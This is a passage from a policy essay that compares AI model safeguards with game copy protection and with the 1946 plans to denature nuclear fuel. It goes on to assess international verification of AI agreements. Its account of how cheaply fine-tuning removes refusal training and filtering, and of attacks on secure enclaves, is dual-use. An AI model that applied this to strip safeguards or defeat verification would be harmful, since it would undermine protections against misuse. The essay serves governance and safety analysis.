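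If the protection lasted 12 weeks, a later crack made almost no difference to revenue, because a game earns little by then. Heise's *Games* reports that Volckmann concluded publishers could then remove the protection "with minimal losses" and might win over customers who dislike it. The publisher of *007 First Light* removed Denuvo from the Steam version two months after launch, according to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026).

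These estimates are rough because Volckmann had no sales figures and used customer reviews and player numbers instead. He also compared cracked games with how they would have done if they had stayed uncracked, so he didn't measure whether a game earns more with Denuvo than with no lock. But the pattern is plausible, and it explains why publishers keep buying a product that fails so often.

Denuvo's copy protection got weaker in late 2025, when pirates created a general bypass. Until then, they had mostly cracked games one at a time. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) explains that some players kept using traditional cracks because they distrusted the bypass, which needed deep access to their computers. The bypass still let pirates play protected games on the day of release, when copy protection is worth most to the publisher.

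### What the law adds

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, the main American law against breaking digital locks, forbids people to bypass a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work or to distribute tools for doing so. In September 2026 Denuvo used it to sue an anonymous cracker known as voices38 over 26 games. Van der Sar notes in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that voices38 had already released cracks for more games before Denuvo filed the suit.

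A court let Denuvo demand information from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam, to identify the game cracker voices38. By late November, Denuvo still had no name. Discord had no email address on record, Reddit objected to the request, and Valve's data pointed to at least five countries. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that the cracker had released another cracked game a few days earlier.

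The threat of legal action seemed to work on others. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) says the group reportedly shut down after a member cited legal action as a concern. Biddle and colleagues had seen legal threats work unevenly against music piracy too. Lawyers quickly closed the central servers and Napster, the first big file-sharing service, because each had an operator they could find. Companies also tend to obey copyright law and police their own networks. Small groups of friends were much harder for lawyers to reach.

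A law against undoing AI safeguards would probably have similar effects. It could make large hosting sites remove modified models and discourage hobbyists from publishing them. That would help because people without technical skill depend on those hobbyists. But a penalty for fine-tuning is unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing.

Such a law could also discourage the people who test safeguards. When Felten's team tried to publish its results on the music watermarks in 2001, the industry sent a letter warning of possible legal action under the 1998 act. The team withdrew its paper and presented it months later. An AI law would need a clear exemption for independent researchers, because they found most of the weaknesses in tamper-resistant models.

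### Keeping something back

Copy protection has lasted longer where the seller kept control of something the customer needed. An online game, for example, can run partly on the seller's servers, so a pirated copy is incomplete. The drawback is that paying customers depend on the servers too. In November 2021, several games that used Denuvo's copy protection stopped working, reportedly because one of Denuvo's domain names had expired.

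Streaming goes further, but its effect depends on what the customer receives. A film service sends the whole film to the screen, where someone can record it. Biddle and colleagues noted in 2002 that a video-capture card costing about $100 could copy television programmes. A game-streaming service sends only pictures of one person's play, and the program can't be copied from recordings, however many there are. Structured access to an AI model is closer to game streaming, and both are forms of custody, but distillation makes the model's recorded answers more useful to a copyist than recordings of a game.

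### Secure hardware as a lock on weights

Engineers are trying to get some of this control on machines they don't own. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that is supposed to keep code and data secret even from the computer's owner. A developer could distribute encrypted weights that only an approved enclave can decrypt and run. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes Nvidia's H100, the first AI chip of its kind with such protection, as offering "a form of digital rights management for AI models". The paper also describes tying weights to the physical fingerprint of one chip, and permanently building a model into a chip's circuits.

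Such hardware would appeal to users because they could run a restricted model privately on their own premises. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes it as a way to govern open models instead of withholding them, and *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences that would keep a set of weights on one device.

The protection usually makes the model slower. *Amulet* (2025) reduces the slowdown by disguising the weights so that an ordinary graphics chip can run most of the computation outside the enclave. Answers took up to 4.8 times as long as with no protection, but this was still about 2.2 times faster than the best earlier method.

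Security is harder when the attacker owns the computer. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves. Chipmakers generally don't claim that their enclaves resist such physical attacks. That may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, but a customer running a locked model at home has full physical access to the hardware.

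Designs made for AI have similar gaps. *Tessera* (2026), a scheme for encrypted weights on personal devices, excludes attacks that measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions from its threat model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that current enclaves "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". It calls for a dedicated device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant boundary, with no general-purpose software. Copy protection on some consoles lasted a long time, which suggests that purpose-built hardware could be a real improvement. But a state intelligence service trying to extract a frontier model would have far more money and equipment than console pirates who wanted free games.

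Someone also has to issue the keys. *CryptoTensors* (2025), an encrypted file format for language models, assumes the key server is trustworthy and doesn't cover how to protect it. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) avoids special hardware by giving each authorised user a key that makes a disguised model work, but that user then holds both the model and the key. If the developer runs the key server and can refuse a key, users depend on the developer much as they would with an API, and they lose the freedom to inspect and change the weights.

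### Where the precedent applies to open weights

Copy protection is a good guide to safeguards that leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Refusal training and most unlearning methods work like the lock on a DVD, because the protected content is already in the file and the user only has to unlock it. The cost of removing these safeguards is also less of a barrier than it appears, because if somebody spends $1,200 to remove them from GLM-5.3 and publishes the result, everyone else can download the altered model.

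Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data makes a model's protection harder to break the first time. An encrypted DVD already contains the whole film, so somebody only has to unlock it, whereas a model that never learned a subject has to be trained on it. Once somebody has done that, filtering doesn't stop the restored model from spreading, because its weights are as easy to copy as any other file.

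There is also far less demand for a model retrained on dangerous virology than for free films or a chatbot that never refuses. Millions of people want free films, and crackers compete for their admiration. The many people who want a chatbot that never refuses have a reason to remove refusals and share the result, which someone dangerous can then use. Those who retrain a model on dangerous virology have good reason to keep it to themselves. Copies might therefore spread slowly, and Biddle and colleagues expected even weak locks to work under that condition. Slow spread would limit casual misuse but wouldn't stop a group that can do the retraining itself.

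Locking an AI model is harder than locking a film in one respect. Users of open weights want to fine-tune them, so the safeguard has to allow some changes and block others, whereas a film player can block all changes because viewers don't need to edit the film.

A delay of weeks also helps much less against catastrophic misuse than against game piracy. A game earns most of its money soon after release, while a dangerous model may stay dangerous for years. Suppose a model stays dangerous for three years, until defences improve enough to make it harmless. A lock that lasts 12 weeks would protect nearly all of a game's revenue, but it would prevent misuse of the model for only about 8% of those three years.

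Those 12 weeks could still be worth more than 8% if defenders used them to fix software, but a government could hardly begin stockpiling vaccines in that time.

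## Whether built-in safeguards could replace inspection between states

A government might agree not to build its own advanced AI if another country gave it a safeguarded model to use instead. Each would then want to know that the other was keeping its promises. The fourth test is whether outsiders can check that a safeguard is present and works. Between rival states, such checks have usually required admitting foreign inspectors, and denaturing was attractive in 1946 partly because it seemed to make much of this inspection unnecessary.

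### Why the 1946 consultants distrusted inspection

Acheson's committee asked five consultants, chaired by Lilienthal, to draft its plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, explains that the consultants began by looking for a way to enforce a ban on atomic weapons through inspection. Seven weeks later they agreed unanimously that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security".

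Some of their reasons were technical. Making fuel and making bombs involved mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards and work out what the operators intended. They would also need to know as much as the operators did, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them.

The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. By one estimate, a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students were working. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone else. They doubted that good scientists would want such an "immense and dreary task", and they thought that constantly questioning a nation's honesty would breed suspicion. A nation that suspected its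 neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only the Atomic Development Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation whatever its owner planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would only have to find it. Denaturing served a similar purpose for the reactors that nations could keep, because fuel that could not readily be made into a bomb would be safe without anyone having to judge the operator's motives.

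The plan still included inspection. The Authority's staff would survey the world for ore and often visit power reactors to inspect them and give engineering advice. If they suspected a secret plant, they might ask a body such as the International Court to request access. But the consultants hoped that controlling the raw materials would make large-scale inspection unnecessary everywhere else.

### What Baruch asked for and Gromyko refused

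American officials disagreed from the start about whether built-in safeguards could replace inspection. Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that General Groves and the chemist James Conant, both members of Acheson's committee, thought the consultants had played down inspection too much. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, moved further toward their view. He warned that the public had overestimated denaturing. Mining interests had objected to international ownership of mines, so he proposed a looser form of control that he called "dominion". He also insisted that the Authority's representatives be free to enter and leave every country.

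Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, rejected both ownership and inspection on these terms. In July 1946 he said the proposed inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty, and he later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". The Soviet Union eventually offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but it would not accept inspectors permanently stationed in the country. Most of the UN commission's members thought the Soviet proposals made almost no provision for secret plants. The commission drafted 21 detailed proposals on inspection but reported a stalemate in May 1948. The Soviet Union exploded its own atomic device the following year.

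One historian whom Wu quotes thinks the Soviet leaders were hiding weakness, since foreigners who travelled freely would have seen how badly the war had damaged the country. A safeguard that worked without visitors would therefore have been especially valuable in these negotiations, but denaturing would still have required visitors to sample the fuel, examine the reactor and, as the scientists had warned in April 1946, make sure that the country had no hidden separation plant. According to Wu, denaturing did not become a major issue in the talks because of doubts about it and Soviet opposition to the rest of the plan.

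A technical safeguard also does not settle who gives up what, and when. The American plan would have moved towards international control in stages, with the United States keeping its lead for part of that time. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and others judge that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the existing nuclear powers keep weapons that other members gave up, became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

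### An AI bargain and what each side would check

Three proposals for AI rely on control of hardware, which would still work if somebody undid a model's safeguards. Under "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stay out. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) would have an international body certify countries that meet minimum standards, and let members limit exports of specialised hardware to the others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and backed by an international AI agency.

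In a bargain based on safeguarded models, the leading states would either share the weights or offer access through a service, and the other states would accept limits on building their own models. The table lists four things one side or the other would want to check.

| Claim to check | Who would want to know | What the check would require |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier filtered the training data | Recipients, their neighbours and the supplier's rivals | Access to the supplier's data and records of the training run |
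| The released model is the one that passed the tests | Recipients | A comparison of files for open weights, or evidence from the supplier's servers for a service |
| The supplier has no copy without the safeguard | Recipients and the supplier's rivals | An account of all the supplier's computing, and a search for undeclared sites |
| Recipients have not retrained the model | The supplier and the recipients' neighbours | An account of nearly every capable chip in each recipient country |

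Open weights are easy to check against the tested model, because the testers can publish a digital fingerprint of the files and anyone who downloads the model can check their copy against it. A government that uses the model as a service never sees the files, so it needs evidence from the provider's machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study, suggests that the provider could prove that its hardware was running the agreed model and was not copying the government's data. Without such proof, the government could not tell whether the provider had quietly made the service worse, as Anthropic planned to do for a small share of requests to Fable 5.

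Filtering is harder to check because the weights do not include a record of the training data. Outsiders can test the model's knowledge, but a model treated with unlearning can fail the test and still retain much of that knowledge. Proof of filtering therefore has to come from the training data and records, which developers guard closely. A recipient also has reason to inspect everything the supplier removed, because a filter aimed at weapons research could also remove politically unwelcome facts.

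A supplier would find it even harder to show that it had kept no unsafeguarded copy. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show others the research it has done, but may have no way to prove that it has done no other research in secret. A supplier would have the same problem with a model, since a copy fits on a few disks. Filtering helps somewhat, because the supplier need never train the dangerous version. But a leading state would probably want an unfiltered model for vaccine research or defence, and might openly insist on keeping one. Recipients would then be accepting an unequal bargain like that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

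The check on retraining would intrude most on the recipients. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that undoing the filter in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment would take about ten hours on one advanced chip. For a country with 10,000 such chips, that is about 0.004% of one day's computing. The retraining could also be done somewhere else. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so inspectors might have to consider gaming computers too.

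A promise not to build a rival frontier model is easier to check. Satellites and intelligence agencies can often detect the large investments in computing and electricity that pretraining requires. Harack and colleagues warn that this may not last. They pessimistically assume that developers will learn to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to cover small sites too. Even so, a full training run would be much harder to hide than a few hours of fine-tuning.

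A state that receives safeguarded weights must therefore make a new promise not to retrain them, which is harder to verify than the promise not to build a rival model. The supplier would not need this new promise if the safeguards were durable enough, but present safeguards are not, especially against a government's resources.

Sharing a service removes the problem of retraining, because the recipient never holds the weights. The supplier would still want to know that the recipient was not reselling access or misusing the model, and Harack and colleagues list checks on staff, domestic regulation and data centres that might show this. The recipient would mainly worry about losing the service. No technical evidence can prove that a supplier will keep it running next year, and Harack and colleagues treat this as a matter of political commitment. Access can end quickly, as it did for Anthropic's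 foreign customers in June 2026.

Recipients may also suspect the safeguard itself. When the United States considered sharing technology to help Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal, the Pakistani government feared the devices would let Washington stop it from using its own weapons. Harack and colleagues report that no method available at the time could determine whether they would. A government that received a foreign AI model with a built-in lock would have similar reason to wonder what else the supplier had built in.

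### Tamper tests

Some of these checks are possible today. Anyone can download open weights and try to undo the safeguards without the supplier's permission, as several independent groups have done. An international body could run the same tests on every model before a treaty classed it as safe. Governments would then know which attacks the safeguard had survived, but not how well it would resist a new one.

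Most published tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as WMDP-Bio. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A supplier could not send such a test to every government that wanted to check the model. The tests also have to stay secret because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them without making it safe. The testers would therefore have to be a small, trusted group, and other governments would have to believe their results.

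### Proofs about training

Cryptography offers a way to check private data without revealing it to the other side. The basic tool is a commitment, a short string that a computer calculates from some data. If d is the data, r is a random number that prevents guessing and H is a standard one-way function, the commitment is

c = H(d, r)

Nobody can work out d from c, and even a tiny change to d gives a different c. In the scheme that Harack describes, a supplier could use commitments to prove that it had filtered a model's training data:

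1. During training, trusted hardware in the supplier's data centre calculates commitments to the data, the code and the finished weights, and gives them to the other side.
2. The supplier later takes the data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have inspected and continue to watch.
3. The neutral centre calculates the commitments again. If they match, the supplier has brought the data it really used.
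4. The other side's test, for example a search for documents on weapons biology, runs on the data inside the centre.
5. Only the result leaves the building, and the centre then erases its memory.

The neutral centre would also have to confirm that this data produced this model. With the training data, code and settings, it could repeat the training and should get nearly the same weights, with small differences caused by the hardware. Repeating all the training would be very expensive for a frontier model, so the centre would probably repeat only selected parts.

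The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have already demonstrated a simpler version, in which the parties jointly inspected a piece of code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. They used confidential computing, which runs code in a protected area of a processor and proves which program ran. Harack thinks the method could be used at scale today for commercial models, including to show that training data contains no dangerous knowledge. The demonstration makes that plausible, although searching the trillions of tokens used to train a rival state's best model would be a much larger job.

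Even a successful proof would show only that a particular search found nothing dangerous in the data, and that search might miss hazardous documents. The proof would also cover only the computers that took part, so a supplier could do a filtered training run in one building and an unfiltered one in another.

### Guarantees built into hardware

A hardware-enabled guarantee is a rule that a machine enforces, or a fact about its work that it can prove to outsiders. For instance, a chip might block its own use in a very large training run without a licence. Harack and colleagues cite work by Petrie and others on "flexible" guarantees, whose rules the parties could update after installing the hardware. Flexibility matters for safeguards on models because new kinds of fine-tuning could make the original rules useless.

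Confidential computing is the main safeguard already available on AI chips. Harack considers it good enough for most commercial purposes but not for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist attacks by the United States or China. The cheap TEE.fail attack on Intel and AMD enclaves supports his caution.

New features inside AI chips would take several years to develop and spread, and chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to cooperate. Other countries would also have to believe that the new circuits had no secret purpose. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A state could therefore take apart a sample of the chips to study them, but it could not fully check the ones it used.

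Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices placed elsewhere in a data centre, such as network equipment that records a cryptographic commitment to all the data passing through it. These devices can be simpler and use older manufacturing methods, so rival states could make them together. Harack and colleagues think some devices might be ready after several months of focused work, but they caution that the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale remain unknown.

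In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. In April 2026 Harack still estimated that a robust system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The neutral data centre is the most uncertain part. Harack and colleagues think its construction could begin immediately, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution.

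All these schemes depend on inspection. Harack and colleagues assume that both sides will examine the hardware in every relevant data centre and then monitor it continuously, since a commitment means little if the supplier has tampered with the machine that made it. But the inspectors would look at equipment and cables, not training data or military plans. This would improve on the inspection that Gromyko refused because it could reveal much less about the country, though foreigners would still have to enter its data centres.

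Some questions might still need human judgement. Harack and colleagues suggest letting an assessor see selected secrets inside the neutral centre and send out only a single yes-or-no answer. Afterwards, the assessor might ordinarily be barred from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In extreme cases, the assessor might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues think would rarely be workable. The consultants of 1946 worried about attracting good people to inspection work, and these conditions would make it even less attractive.

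### Giving the models to an international body

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, revive the consultants' more radical idea. Under an "International Monopoly", one organisation would control the most advanced AI, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium and its processing. They argue that this would require less invasive monitoring than a treaty that lets every state develop AI under agreed limits. The reasoning is probably the same as in 1946. If only one body may run frontier projects, inspectors need only find any unauthorised ones, without judging their purpose.

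States would have to give up some sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers had restricted a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. They also note that international nuclear inspections apply mainly to regional powers, and that great powers have never accepted anything so invasive. They conclude that it is too early to say whether a monopoly, a treaty with verification or a looser non-proliferation regime is most feasible.

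Such a body could keep the weights in neutral data centres and offer access to every member. Harack and colleagues see practical advantages in this. Tests could run next to the model, so the weights would never have to leave the building. A state that had placed some of its own chips there would lose them if it left the agreement, which would give it a reason to stay. Harack and colleagues also consider joint projects easier to verify than most other AI agreements, because members can see what the institution they share is doing.

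The 1946 plan would have spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a country that seized those on its territory would gain no great advantage over the others. With AI, the body could erase its weights during an attack, which nobody could have done with a stockpile of uranium. But an insider could copy the weights without anyone noticing, and one copy would give a thief the whole model. Spreading the weights among many countries would make the members more equal but also give thieves more places to steal them from.

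The body could share benefits without sharing capability. Harack and colleagues list cash payments as one possible agreement, and note that a recipient of cash might not have to prove anything about its own conduct. The recipient would have no model to misuse or retrain, but it would also have none for its hospitals and schools, and it would be just as dependent on whoever made the payments.

A monopoly that held only today's frontier models would have little left to withhold, because open-weight models would soon catch up. Its members would also have to stop developers outside it, which would again require searching for undeclared data centres.

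### Less to inspect, or less reason to look

The best argument for built-in safeguards is that they could reduce how much inspection is needed, even if they can't eliminate it. The consultants wanted inspection to be "so limited and so simplified" that it would be practical. Universities with small reactors and denatured fuel would have needed only occasional visits, so the Authority could have concentrated on mines and separation plants. If hospitals and schools around the world used models trained without weapons biology data, inspectors could likewise concentrate on the few places that held models trained on unfiltered data.

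Denaturing works as a safeguard for uranium because undoing it requires an enrichment plant, which inspectors can look for. For AI models trained on data filtered to remove hazardous material, the nearest equivalent to looking for enrichment plants would be to monitor the few institutions that hold scarce hazardous texts, such as unpublished weapons research, instead of every computer.

Critics may argue that a safeguard could make governments feel secure enough to put off harder agreements. Belief in denatured plutonium gave similar false comfort in the 1970s, when defenders of West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil relied on it. With AI, a government that trusts filtering might publish a powerful model and feel less urgency about tracking chips or building a neutral data centre. That delay would be serious if verification takes several years to develop.

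This danger is more serious at present for open weights, because an inspector would have almost no way to notice somebody undoing the safeguards. The case for less inspection is stronger for models offered as services, where inspectors have a limited number of data centres to watch. Filtering the data before training would still be worthwhile there, since it would make a stolen copy less immediately useful.

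An AI agreement would also need a body that kept trying to undo the safeguards it had approved, as a counterpart to the Authority's own weapons research. If that body succeeded, it could order members to suspend a shared service the same day. It could also declare a published model dangerous, but the recipients would already have the weights.
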